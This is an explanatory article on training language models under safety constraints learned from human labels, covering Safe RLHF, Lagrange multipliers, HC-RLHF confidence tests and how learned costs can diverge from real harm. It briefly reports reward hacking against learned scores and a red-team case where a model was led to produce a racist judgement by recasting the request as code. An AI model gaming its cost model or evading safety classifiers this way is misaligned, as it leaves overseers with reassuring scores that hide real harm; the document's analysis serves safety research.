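# Satisfying a safety constraint learned from noisy human labels

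## How a safety constraint is learned from human judgements

A safety constraint is a limit on how much harm an AI system may do while doing its task. A warehouse robot might have to keep its collisions below some number per shift, and a chatbot might have to keep harmful answers below some share of all its answers. Designers train the system to perform as well as it can without exceeding the limit.

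A sensor can count collisions but not harmful answers, so developers ask people to judge a sample of a language model's answers, train a second model to predict those judgements, and keep the predicted harm under a limit. Because the predictions are sometimes wrong, a system can stay within the limit and still do more harm than its designers meant to allow.

### Reward, cost and budget

A *policy* is the rule by which a system chooses its actions. For a language model, it is the probability distribution over answers to a prompt. Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error: the system acts, a number called the *reward* comes back, and training makes well-rewarded actions more likely. The constrained version adds a second number, the *cost*, for whatever the designers want little of, and a *budget* $d$, the highest average cost they will accept. The problem is then

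$$\max_{\pi}\; J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d,$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $J_R$ its expected reward and $J_C$ its expected cost. For a robot, both quantities add up over a whole run, usually with less weight on later steps. A chatbot that answers a single question produces one answer, with one reward and one cost.

Mathematicians call this a constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process describes a task by its states, the available actions, and the probability that an action in one state leads to another. The constrained version adds costs and limits on those costs. Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) develops the theory for a single controller with several aims at once, such as short delays and high throughput.

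A budget lets a hospital, for example, state its limit on harm directly, in units of cost, while training finds how much weight to give the cost relative to the reward. It would be simpler to subtract a fixed multiple of the cost from the reward and maximize the result, but then the hospital would have to choose the multiple. It may know that it will tolerate one harmful answer in a hundred, but it can't know in advance which multiple will produce that rate.

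### The Lagrange multiplier as a price

The usual way to find the weight is the Lagrangian method, which turns the constrained problem into an unconstrained one with an adjustable penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)=J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi)-d\bigr),\qquad \lambda\ge 0.$$

The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ sets how heavily cost counts against reward. An answer with a reward of 3 and a cost of 4 scores 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1 when $\lambda$ is 0.5, so training favours it over an answer that scores 0. When $\lambda$ is 1, the same answer scores 3 − 4 = −1, and training makes it less likely.

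Training moves the price as it goes. After each update of the policy, the algorithm estimates the average cost and applies the rule

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\bigl\{0,\;\lambda_k+K\,(J_C(\pi_k)-d)\bigr\},$$

with $K$ a small step size. While the policy is over budget the price rises, and when there is slack it falls, to zero if the limit turns out not to matter. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, a paper of 2019, supplies the reason to expect this to work. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that the priced problem and the constrained problem have the same best value, provided that some policy meets every limit with room to spare.

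That theorem is about the optimum, and a training run can spend a long time away from it. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) trained simulated robots to reach goals while avoiding hazards, and in most of the environments the cost overshot its limit or swung above and below it. This happened because the Lagrange multiplier, the weight given to the cost, is a running total of past violations, so it is still low when the cost first climbs and still high after the cost has come down. For a four-legged robot with a cost limit of 200, the multiplier lagged the cost by a quarter of a cycle. Adding a term for the size of the current violation damped the swings, and adding another for how fast the cost was growing removed the overshoot. Constrained policy optimization, a different remedy introduced in 2017, checks the predicted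 cost of each update and backtracks if the update would break the limit (*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, 2025).

All of these methods assume the cost is already available. This assumption was reasonable in the robot experiments, because the simulator generated a cost whenever the robot touched a hazard. With text, someone has to build the cost first.

### Safe RLHF

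Most chatbots are trained partly with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In its basic form, people compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer, a reward model learns to predict those preferences, and training adjusts the policy to score well on the reward model. Each preference combines everything the rater cares about, which is a problem when the rater's aims conflict. For example, if a prompt asks how to become a serial killer, one answer might refuse and the other might give a well-organized plan. The plan follows the instruction better but the refusal is safer, so a rater who can express only one preference has to decide privately how much each consideration counts.

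*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separates human judgements of helpfulness from judgements of safety and treats safety as a constraint. It has become the standard example of a constraint learned from human labels.

Raters first mark each question and answer as safe or unsafe. The guidelines list 14 categories of harm, from hate speech to financial crime, and an answer counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any of them. The raters then rank two answers to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, ignoring the other quality each time.

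The helpfulness rankings train a reward model $R$. It rests on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one item to another depends only on the difference of their scores. Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_R=-\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log\sigma\bigl(R(y_w)-R(y_l)\bigr)\bigr],\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $y_w$ is the answer the rater found more helpful and $y_l$ the other one (both scores also depend on the prompt, which the formula leaves out).

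The cost model $C$ learns from the harmlessness rankings and from the safe/unsafe labels together:

$$\mathcal{L}_C=-\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log\sigma\bigl(C(y_w)-C(y_l)\bigr)\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log\sigma\bigl(s_w\,C(y_w)\bigr)+\log\sigma\bigl(s_l\,C(y_l)\bigr)\bigr].$$

Here $y_w$ is the *more harmful* answer of the pair, and $s$ is +1 for an answer labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled harmless. The comparison term trains the model to score the more harmful answer higher. If the model gives that answer 3 and the other 1, the term adds 0.13 to the loss; with the scores swapped, it adds 2.13. The label terms train the model to score harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below it. A harmful answer adds 0.05 to the loss if it scores +3 and 3.05 if it scores −3.

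Dai and colleagues justify the label terms by imagining an answer that sits exactly on the border between safe and unsafe and has a score of zero. Labelling an answer harmful then amounts to ranking it as more harmful than the imaginary one, so labels and rankings fit into a single Bradley–Terry model. Rankings alone show only which answer is worse, so the labels are needed to give the score a zero point. Zero is the *cut-off*, the score above which the model counts an answer as harmful.

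The aim was for every answer to have a cost of zero or less, but reinforcement learning offers no easy way to guarantee that for all possible answers, so the constraint limits the average cost instead. In the paper, the condition is that average cost plus $d$ is at most zero, so the budget as defined here is $-d$. A budget of −3 means that the average cost must be at least three points on the safe side of the cut-off, but it does not by itself set the share of answers that may be harmful.

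During training, the price follows the rule

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\,g_k,$$

where $g_k$ is the average learned cost minus the budget and $\alpha$ is a step size. Working with the logarithm keeps the price above zero. In the third round the price started at 1 and $\alpha$ was 0.04, so an excess of two points would raise the price to about 1.08 in one step, and a slack of two points would lower it to about 0.92. The algorithm estimates $g_k$ from a moving average of the cost model's outputs. No human judgement enters at this stage: if the cost model scores a harmful answer as safe, the price responds as though the answer were safe.

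A further penalty, based on the KL divergence, discourages the policy from moving far from its *reference policy*, the policy before optimization. The KL divergence measures how much the two policies' distributions over answers differ on average.

### Three rounds of training

Researchers ran the whole procedure three times, starting from Alpaca-7B, a small chat model that gave both harmful and harmless answers to the same prompts. In each round they sampled three to six answers per prompt from the current model, had them judged, trained new reward and cost models, and tuned the chat model. The three rounds produced Beaver-v1, v2 and v3. Before the second and third rounds, researchers also attacked the latest model and added the prompts that worked. Some attacks simply changed the form of the request. For example, Beaver-v1 would not give a racist judgement of government officials when asked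 directly, but it could be led to write a Python program that made the same judgement.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 5,318 | 4,893 | 5,550 |
| Prompts from attacks | 0 | 464 | 636 |
| Pairs of answers | 31,335 | 30,523 | 33,300 |
| Pairs with both answers unsafe | 43.7% | 20.8% | 5.9% |
| Budget for the average learned cost | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Cost model agrees with raters on which answer is more harmful | 74.47% | 76.07% | 74.17% |
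| Cost model agrees with the safe/unsafe label | 95.62% | 84.54% | 85.88% |

The three rounds produced 95,158 pairs. Seventy raters, selected from about 200 candidates, labelled them after passing a test that required 90% agreement with the researchers' answer key. The researchers rechecked at least a tenth of every batch and accepted it only if they agreed with 90% or more of the labels. The raters agreed with each other less often, 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. When they had to give one overall preference, they agreed only 61.65% of the time.

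The last row of the table shows that the cost model's agreement with the safety labels fell by about ten points after the first round. A likely reason is that fewer cases were easy. The answers now came from a policy that had already been trained away from obvious harm, and some of the prompts were included because they had led an earlier model to give harmful answers. Whatever the cause, a cost model's accuracy depends on which model's answers it scores. The figures also measure agreement with recorded labels, some of which are wrong.

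The policy did improve a great deal. On the evaluation prompts, raters judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers harmful, compared with 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. When people compared answers directly, Beaver-v3 scored 238 Elo points higher on harmlessness and 364 points higher on helpfulness. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 238 means winning about four comparisons in five. Many of the evaluation prompts were written to provoke harm, so the percentages don't measure how often either model gives harmful answers in ordinary use.

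Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 did worse than a weight adjusted during training. Using the output of a plain safe/unsafe classifier as the cost reduced harm much less than using their combined cost model.

The 2.45% figure came from people reading the answers and counting. The constraint could not have supplied it, because it established only that an average score was on the right side of a threshold. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024) also did not rely on the two learned scores to decide when to stop training. In the conference version of their paper, they warn that continued training against the same reward and cost models easily leads to reward hacking, where scores improve but behaviour does not. They used a small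 human evaluation and a separately trained scoring model to compare versions of the policy from different points in the same run, and kept one that had been trained enough but not too much. Annotation cost about 70,000 US dollars, and each round took roughly two weeks of rating and another week of quality control, compared with 10 to 20 hours of training.

These results are for a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023 and are now dated, but the framework is still in use. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) released a larger successor dataset with 265,000 labelled question–answer pairs. Some later methods replace the limit on the average with a high-confidence guarantee. Others, like the one in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), leave the model's weights unchanged and apply the trade-off as the model generates text. The experiments in *Robust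 General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measure harm with a cost model released by the Safe RLHF project.

### A running example

In a simpler, hypothetical case, a developer decides that at most 1% of an assistant's answers to medical questions may be harmful. Before optimization, 2% are harmful.

The *true cost* of an answer is the harm that the constraint is meant to limit. Here it is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, so the average true cost is the share of harmful answers, and the budget $d$ is 1%. The developer cannot observe the true cost for every answer, so they use a classifier trained on human labels. Its output, the *learned cost*, is 1 if it flags the answer and 0 if it does not.

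Between the true cost and the learned cost stands the *human verdict*, the label that a careful rater following the instructions would give. A careful rater can still miss a dangerous drug interaction, and a tired one can record the wrong label. For now, suppose that labels, verdicts and true cost all agree, so that the only mistakes are the classifier's. It flags 90% of harmful answers and 1% of harmless ones. Out of 10,000 answers from the reference policy, that gives:

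| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Harmless | 98 | 9,702 | 9,800 |
| Total | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

The classifier flags 2.78% of all answers. The 20 harmful answers it lets through are *missed violations*, 0.2% of the total, and the 98 harmless answers it flags are *false alarms*. It classifies 9,882 answers correctly, an accuracy of about 98.8%, which is only slightly better than the 98% a classifier would get by never flagging anything.

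The developer now trains the assistant to be as helpful as possible while keeping the share of flagged answers at or below 1%. The policy starts at 2.78%, above this limit, so the penalty on flagged answers rises and the policy changes. Suppose training ends with exactly 1% flagged.

A flagged share of 1% doesn't show that the assistant has stopped giving harmful answers. The classifier's rates of 90% and 1% describe how it performs on answers from the *reference* policy, which training has replaced. If those rates still held, a harmful share of $h$ would give a flagged share of $0.9h+0.01(1-h)$, which is 1% only when $h$ is zero, so false alarms alone would use up the whole budget. With the new policy, the flagged share can fall because the assistant gives less harmful advice, because it avoids harmless phrasings that set off false alarms, or because its harmful answers have come to resemble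 the 20 that the classifier missed. The learned cost is 1% in each case, but the true cost may differ widely.

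## What "the constraint is satisfied" can mean

In the medical example, the classifier flagged exactly 1% of the assistant's answers at the end of training, which is the budget. If the developer announces that the constraint is satisfied, the statement is true of the answers they sampled. Listeners may also take it to mean that the classifier would flag at most 1% of all the answers the assistant would give, that careful raters would reject at most 1%, or that at most 1% would harm patients.

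### Four quantities that can be under the limit

The share of flagged answers in a sample can be within the limit even when the policy's overall share is above it. Suppose the developer counted 40 flags in 4,000 answers, but the classifier would flag 1.2% of everything the assistant writes. Samples of 4,000 answers would then contain 48 flags on average, and about one in seven would contain 40 or fewer.

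The classifier's true flag rate can be within the limit even when the share of answers that human raters would reject is above it. Suppose a user with toothache asks how much paracetamol to take, and the assistant calmly recommends twice the maximum daily dose and adds a reminder to drink water. A careful rater would check the dose and reject the answer, but the classifier, which was trained on more obvious examples, does not flag it. With enough answers like this, raters would reject more than 1% of the assistant's output while the classifier flags less than 1%.

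Raters can also approve a harmful answer. Suppose a woman who takes the contraceptive pill asks for something herbal to lift her mood. The assistant suggests St John's wort, which can stop the pill from working. It lists the herb's mild side effects and advises her to see a doctor if she feels no better in a few weeks, but doesn't mention the effect on the pill. The guidelines ask raters to look for dangerous doses and for advice that keeps people away from treatment. The answer contains neither, so a careful rater approves it. That rater has applied the guidelines correctly, and ten more raters using the same guidelines would also approve the answer.

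### The excess harm as a sum of four gaps

Let $\hat C$ be the average learned cost in the developer's sample, $\bar C$ its true average under the optimized policy, $\bar V$ the average human verdict (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless) and $\bar H$ the average harm. The amount by which harm exceeds the budget is then

$$\bar H-d=(\hat C-d)+(\bar C-\hat C)+(\bar V-\bar C)+(\bar H-\bar V).$$

This identity needs no assumptions, because $\hat C$, $\bar C$ and $\bar V$ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel and leave $\bar H-d$. All the quantities must be in the same units. The formula works directly for the medical classifier, whose output is 0 or 1, but a score like the one in Safe RLHF would first have to be converted into the share of answers above the cut-off.

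Suppose that raters would reject 1.7% of the optimized assistant's answers and that 2% are in fact harmful:

| Gap | Calculation | Percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled learned cost − budget | 1.0 − 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Sampling error | 1.2 − 1.0 | +0.2 |
| Human verdict − learned cost | 1.7 − 1.2 | +0.5 |
| Harm − human verdict | 2.0 − 1.7 | +0.3 |
| Harm − budget | 2.0 − 1.0 | +1.0 |

The assistant is as harmful as it was before optimization, and the only gap the developer has looked at is zero.

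The third gap is a net figure, so the classifier's two kinds of error can cancel out. Suppose that in 10,000 answers it missed 150 that raters would reject and flagged 100 that they would approve. The gap would be (150 − 100)/10,000, or half a percentage point. If it missed only 100, the gap would be zero, even though 100 answers that raters would reject still got through.

The gap also has to be measured on the optimized policy's answers. In 10,000 answers from the reference policy, the classifier missed 20 harmful ones and raised 98 false alarms, so the gap was −0.78 points. Anyone who measured it there would have concluded that the classifier overstates harm and that a limit on flags is cautious.

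### On average, with high probability, on every output

A constraint can also limit either the average cost or the cost of each answer. The medical budget limits an average. When the cost is a graded score, very safe answers can offset unsafe ones. If nine answers score −4 and a tenth scores +6, the average is −3. That meets the budget Dai and colleagues set in their last two rounds, even though the cost model classifies the tenth answer as harmful. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) coined the term "safety compensation" for this effect. In its experiments, some models met the average constraint at the start and still gave many unsafe answers. Further training on the average constraint did not make them safer, but training on a constraint for each answer reduced the number of unsafe ones.

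A similar problem arises when developers fine-tune a safe model and want to keep it safe. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) measures how much less likely fine-tuning has made the desired safe response to each prompt in a set. It proves that a limit on the average loss still allows serious losses on a sizeable fraction of the prompts. For example, a limit of 0.1 on the average allows an unacceptable loss of 1 on a tenth of the prompts if the rest are unchanged. The paper proposes a *chance constraint*, which limits the share of prompts whose loss may cross a threshold. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) constrains each training example separately. In its comparison on Llama2-7b, average constraints made refusals of unsafe prompts more likely than a fixed penalty did, but the likelihood varied more from prompt to prompt.

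"With high probability" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. In a chance constraint, the probability is over outputs. For example, at most 1% of answers may be over the threshold. In a high-confidence guarantee, the probability is over the data the developer drew. If the developer repeated the procedure many times with fresh data, at most 10% of the runs, say, would produce a policy whose *average* cost was over budget. A policy can meet both conditions and still fail on individual answers. At a million answers a month, 10,000 could be over the threshold.

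Other guarantees limit the expected cost averaged over repetitions of the procedure. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) give one in *Conformal Policy Control*, compare it with the high-confidence type, and find that neither is always stronger. Ten equally likely runs with a cost limit of 1% illustrate this. If nine runs produce policies with a cost of 1% and the tenth produces one with a cost of 50%, only one run in ten exceeds the limit, but the average cost is 5.9%. If five runs produce policies with a cost of 0.5% and five produce policies with a cost of 1.5%, the average is exactly 1%, but half the runs exceed the limit.

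The strictest constraint applies to every output. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) aims for safe responses with a probability approaching one, by steering the model as it generates text. But making the constraint stricter doesn't improve the measure of harm. *BSO* (2026) starts from a policy that multiplies each answer's probability under the reference policy by $e^{(R-Ps)/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to one. Here $R$ is the answer's helpfulness, $s$ is its safety label (1 for unsafe, 0 for safe), $P$ is the penalty for an unsafe label, and $\beta$ controls how closely the policy stays to the reference policy. As $P$ grows without limit, the probability of every answer with $s=1$ goes to zero. The St John's wort answer has $s=0$, so the penalty doesn't apply to it at any value of $P$.

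### A certificate for the learned cost

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, extend Safe RLHF with a statistical test. Their method, HC-RLHF, belongs to the *Seldonian framework*, which Philip Thomas and colleagues introduced in 2019 and named after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The user of a Seldonian algorithm supplies a function $g$ that is positive when a solution is unsafe, together with an acceptable failure probability $\delta$. The algorithm must then satisfy

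$$\Pr\bigl(g(\mathrm{alg}(D))\le 0\bigr)\ge 1-\delta,$$

where $D$ is the data and $\mathrm{alg}(D)$ is whatever the algorithm returns. The idea goes back to Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015), where the user picks a minimum level of performance and the algorithm returns a policy below it with probability at most $\delta$.

In HC-RLHF the function is

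$$g(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\bigl[C_\psi(x,y)\bigr]-\tau,$$

where $C_\psi$ is the learned cost of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ and $\tau$ is the threshold, which plays the part of the budget $d$. A policy therefore counts as safe when its average learned cost is at or below $\tau$.

The algorithm first splits the prompts in two. One part serves to train a candidate policy, and the other stays out of training so that it can serve as a test. Training maximizes reward under a deliberately pessimistic constraint,

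$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}[C_\psi]+K(\delta)\,\hat{\mathbb{S}}[C_\psi]\le\tau,$$

where $\hat{\mathbb{E}}$ and $\hat{\mathbb{S}}$ are the mean and standard deviation over sampled answers. Optimization compares a great many policies on the same prompts and tends to settle on one that looks safer there than it is, so a candidate trained right up to the limit would often fail on new prompts. The factor $K$ adds a margin to allow for this:

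$$K(\delta)=4\,\frac{t_{1-\delta,\,B-1}}{\sqrt B}+2\,\frac{t_{1-\delta,\,n_s-1}}{\sqrt{n_s}}.$$

$B$ is the number of answers in a training batch, $n_s$ the number of test prompts, and $t$ a quantile of Student's t distribution. Chittepu and colleagues chose the multipliers 4 and 2 by experiment. With a batch of 128, 4,000 test prompts and $\delta=0.1$, $K$ is about 0.5. If the costs have a standard deviation of 4, their average must then be about two points below the threshold.

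The guarantee comes from the test that follows. The candidate answers the $m$ held-out prompts, the cost model scores the answers, and the algorithm computes an upper bound on the average cost,

$$U=\bar Z+\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt m}\,t_{1-\delta,\,m-1},$$

with $\bar Z$ the mean score and $\hat\sigma$ the standard deviation. If $U$ is at or below $\tau$, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can go back to the earlier model or collect more data. (The printed algorithm compares the bound with zero, which is the same test only when $\tau=0$.)

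The medical assistant would fail this test with 40 flags in 4,000 answers. The sampled share is exactly 1%, but the upper bound at $\delta=0.1$ is 1.2%. To pass, it could have at most 32 flags, or 0.8%.

The proof that the test works is short:

1. Suppose the algorithm returns a policy whose true average cost is above $\tau$.
2. It returns a policy only when $U\le\tau$, so the true average must be above $U$.
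3. $U$ is an upper bound that fails with probability at most $\delta$.
4. The algorithm therefore returns such a policy with probability at most $\delta$.

For step 3 to hold, the test prompts must be independent draws from the prompts the system will meet, and the sample mean must follow a normal distribution. The second condition holds approximately in large samples. In the medical example, an exact calculation for yes-or-no flags would allow 31 flags instead of 32, so the approximation matters little. Hoeffding's inequality, which Chittepu and colleagues offer as an alternative, requires only a known range for the costs, but it makes the test much stricter. With 4,000 answers it adds 1.7 percentage points to the sampled share, so the assistant would fail even with no flags. It would need at least 11,513 test answers to have any chance of passing.

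The proof does not refer to harm or human judgement, so all four steps would still hold if $C_\psi$ were the number of commas in an answer. The random data $D$ consists of prompts, and the cost model is already fixed when the test begins, so the human labels are not part of $D$. A wrong label changes what $C_\psi$ measures but does not affect $\delta$.

Of the four gaps, the theorem deals with sampling error. A pass means, with the stated confidence, that the first two gaps add up to zero or less. Suppose a retrained assistant gets 32 flags and passes. If the other two gaps still add up to 0.8 percentage points, up to 1.8% of its answers could be harmful and the certificate would still be correct.

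The confidence level applies to all training runs, including those that return "No Solution Found", which counts as a safe result. With $\delta=0.1$, the probability that a run returns a policy over the limit is at most 0.1, but the share of returned policies that are over the limit can be much higher. Suppose training always produces candidates slightly over the limit. The test would reject most of them and wrongly pass up to a tenth. Every returned policy would then be over the limit, and the theorem would still hold.

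Trying again after a rejection weakens the guarantee further. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects a bound for an algorithm that runs repeatedly. The chance of a wrong acceptance over $k$ runs is at most $k\delta$, not $2\delta$ as the original paper stated. At $\delta=0.1$, five attempts raise that bound to 50%. Reusing the same test prompts each time makes the problem worse, because earlier results have influenced the training and the prompts are no longer held out.

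Chittepu and colleagues also assume that the mix of prompts stays the same after deployment, and they warn that users may rephrase requests to evade detection. Suppose the classifier flags 0.5% of the assistant's answers to ordinary questions and 10% of its answers to questions designed to provoke harm. If 2% of questions are designed to provoke harm, it flags 0.69% of all answers, which is within the budget. If 10% are, it flags 1.45%, which is over the budget, even though the assistant hasn't changed.

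### How Chittepu and colleagues tested it

One experiment ran HC-RLHF 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B, a small language model, to measure how often it returns a policy that breaks the limit on learned cost. Each run used $\tau=0$, $\delta=0.1$ and a resampled training set of 1,000 prompts. None of the resulting policies broke the limit on a large held-out set. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 clean runs would occur about 4% of the time, so the result only narrowly supports the claimed rate. All 30 candidates also passed the safety test, so the experiment did not show whether the test fulfills its purpose of catching bad candidates.

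In another experiment, Chittepu and colleagues trained Llama3.2-3B with five different thresholds (0, −4, −7, −9 and −12), using 72,000 prompts for training and 4,000 for the safety test. HC-RLHF met all five thresholds, and Safe RLHF met all but −9 and −12. They ran each method once per threshold, which they acknowledge is too few runs to establish a failure rate.

Both experiments evaluated the trained models with the learned cost, the same function that training had constrained. This is the right way to check the theorem, which is about that function, but it provides no evidence about the last two gaps. The thresholds are also hard to interpret as levels of harm, because Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model only on comparisons, without the safe/unsafe labels that gave the Safe RLHF score its zero point. Even a score of −12 therefore does not correspond to any particular rate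 of harmful answers.

The HC-RLHF paper did use an outside judge for some comparisons. The main text calls it GPT-4, but the appendix lists gpt-4o-mini. On 100 unseen prompts, with both methods applied to Llama3.2-3B, the judge rated HC-RLHF's answer less harmful 46 times and Safe RLHF's answer less harmful 29 times, with 25 ties. If the two methods were equally harmless, a difference at least this large would occur about 6% of the time. On helpfulness, HC-RLHF won 55 to 30. The harmlessness results for Qwen2.5-3B were similar, at 49 to 33.

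These comparisons are the paper's best evidence that the lower learned cost reflects less harm, because the judge had no part in the training. But they are relative, so a model can win most comparisons with another and still be well over an absolute limit. The judge's opinion is also, like the learned cost, a proxy for human judgment.

### A guarantee about a reward nobody observes

*High-Confidence Policy Improvement from Human Feedback* (Tse, Thomas and Niekum, 2025) gives a guarantee about the true reward, which is what people care about. Its algorithm, POSTPI, has no access to that reward and takes only a set of human preferences, an initial policy and a failure probability $\delta$. It returns a policy whose true reward is lower than the initial policy's with probability at most $\delta$. POSTPI reliably met this guarantee in Safety Gymnasium, a suite of simulated robot tasks.

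The guarantee is relative to a starting point. If the medical assistant starts with 2% harmful answers, an equally harmful policy with the same true reward would still satisfy the guarantee, even though the budget is 1%. It also applies to overall performance, so a gain in helpfulness could offset an increase in harm unless the true reward counts harm heavily enough.

Still, a claim about true reward is stronger than one about a learned cost, and preference data can't support it without an assumption about how the preferences arise. Suppose raters consistently prefer confident medical answers to hesitant ones. They might be right, because the confident answers come from better information, or wrong, because the confident tone hides mistakes. The preference data are identical in both cases, so an algorithm that uses only the data must return the confident policy with the same probability in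 both. If the raters are wrong, that policy is worse than the hesitant one the algorithm started from, so the guarantee allows the algorithm to return it with probability at most $\delta$. The same limit then applies when the raters are right and the confident policy is better. To be useful in that case, the algorithm has to rely on an assumption that rules out the other.

Robotics has a close parallel. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, guarantee with high probability that a robot's true expected cost stays within budget throughout learning. They take the cost function as given, but the robot does not know how its surroundings respond to its actions. They note that no policy can be certified as safe without structural assumptions about those responses, and they mainly assume that a prior model of the dynamics is accurate up to a known bound.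 With human preferences, the unknown is how a rater chooses between two answers given their true quality, and certifying safety requires an equivalent bound on the rater's errors.

*Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) states conditions of this kind for a different algorithm that learns from comparisons. All comparisons must come from one fixed model of preference, and each choice must be generated independently according to that model. Real rating projects can break the first condition when the guidelines are revised halfway through or raters grow tired, and the second when raters share a misconception. If a hundred raters all believe that herbal remedies are harmless, their verdicts contain little more information than one rater's.

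The usual model of preference is Bradley–Terry, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends reading as a local approximation to a complicated feedback process. Some of the model's predictions are easy to check. If raters prefer answer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, the score differences are about 1 each, so they should prefer A to C 88% of the time. If they do so only 75% of the time, the model is wrong for those answers. In three studies, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to bring people's preferences closer to the model that an algorithm assumes by showing them quantities derived from the model, training them on it, or rewording the question.

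A good fit to the Bradley–Terry model would not test the main assumption, which is that the score tracks harm. Raters who overrate confidence by the same amount every time can fit the model perfectly, with scores that measure quality plus confidence. Comparisons can show that people choose as if they were consulting a single score. Checking whether that score tracks harm requires data on patient outcomes, or at least the judgment of people who know more than the raters.

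### From "certified" to "safe"

Descriptions of constrained training sometimes move directly from the learned measure to safety. *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (2025), for instance, describes Safe RLHF as keeping a learned safety metric below a threshold, and concludes that the resulting policy offers "a stronger safety guarantee" than policies trained only to avoid low rewards. As a comparison between training methods, that may be right. As an argument that a particular system is safe, it depends on several further premises:

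1. The test prompts represent the prompts the system will receive in use.
2. The statistical bound is valid, which requires a held-out sample and an allowance for repeated attempts.
3. On the optimized policy's answers, human verdicts are no worse on average than the learned cost, or the excess fits within whatever room is left under the budget.
4. Harm is no worse on average than the human verdicts, or that excess fits too.
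5. An average harm at or below $d$ is good enough for this use.

The first two premises establish that the average learned cost is within budget, and HC-RLHF gives good reason to accept them as long as the prompts don't change. The third and fourth premises extend the conclusion from learned cost to harm.

Accuracy figures for cost models support the third premise less than they seem to. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) reports a cost model that agrees with human safety judgements about 92% of the time. That is high for a cost model, but the remaining 8% is eight times the medical assistant's budget. We can't tell from the agreement rate alone whether the disagreements are mostly false alarms, in which case the learned cost overstates harm, or mostly dangerous answers that look safe.

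A more direct way to support the third premise is to run the HC-RLHF test on human verdicts. Raters would judge the candidate's answers to the 4,000 held-out prompts, and the developer would use their verdicts instead of the learned costs in the formula for $U$. The same theorem would then apply to the share of answers that raters reject, which would remove the third gap from the argument. Every new candidate would need a new round of rating, but Dai and colleagues' raters judged more than 95,000 pairs of answers, so 4,000 single verdicts is not unreasonable.

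The raters in that test would still approve the advice about St John's wort. To check the fourth premise, the developer might ask pharmacists to review a sample of the approved answers, or find out what happened to users who took the advice.

The fifth premise is a judgement about what the limit should be. In the medical example, every harmful answer has a cost of 1, whether it leads to a rash or a death, so two assistants that each give harmful answers 1% of the time can do very different amounts of damage. A hospital that cares about the difference would have to include severity in the cost, or set separate limits for the worst outcomes, before the other premises could help.

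## Errors in human safety labels and what they do to the learned cost

The medical classifier learned from human-recorded labels that have so far always matched the human verdict, but in a real rating project some labels are wrong. The *flip rate* is the probability that a recorded label is the opposite of the human verdict. In the medical example, a flip rate of only 5% makes nearly three-quarters of the "harmful" labels wrong. The damage to the learned cost depends on which labels are wrong as well as how many.

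### Kinds of label error

The simplest kind of error is a random flip, where a rater means to click "harmless" but clicks "harmful", or the reverse. Statisticians call this symmetric noise when every answer has the same chance of being mislabeled, whichever label is correct.

Label errors are one-sided when most of them go in the same direction. Raters told to flag anything doubtful will mark many harmless answers as harmful, while raters paid a fixed fee per answer may skim and miss harmful ones.

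The chance of an error can also depend on the answer itself. If the assistant gives a dose of the thyroid hormone levothyroxine in milligrams instead of micrograms, the dose is a thousand times too high, but a tired rater can easily miss the wrong unit. Hardly anyone would misread an answer that recommends drinking bleach. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives every item its own pair of flip rates, one for each direction. These rates generally can't be estimated from the noisy labels alone, so the method also needs a small set of trusted labels.

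Finally, two raters can both read an answer carefully and disagree about whether it is harmful. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) distinguishes this kind of uncertainty from noise. An item's label may be uncertain before anyone makes a mistake, and noise is the uncertainty that labelling adds.

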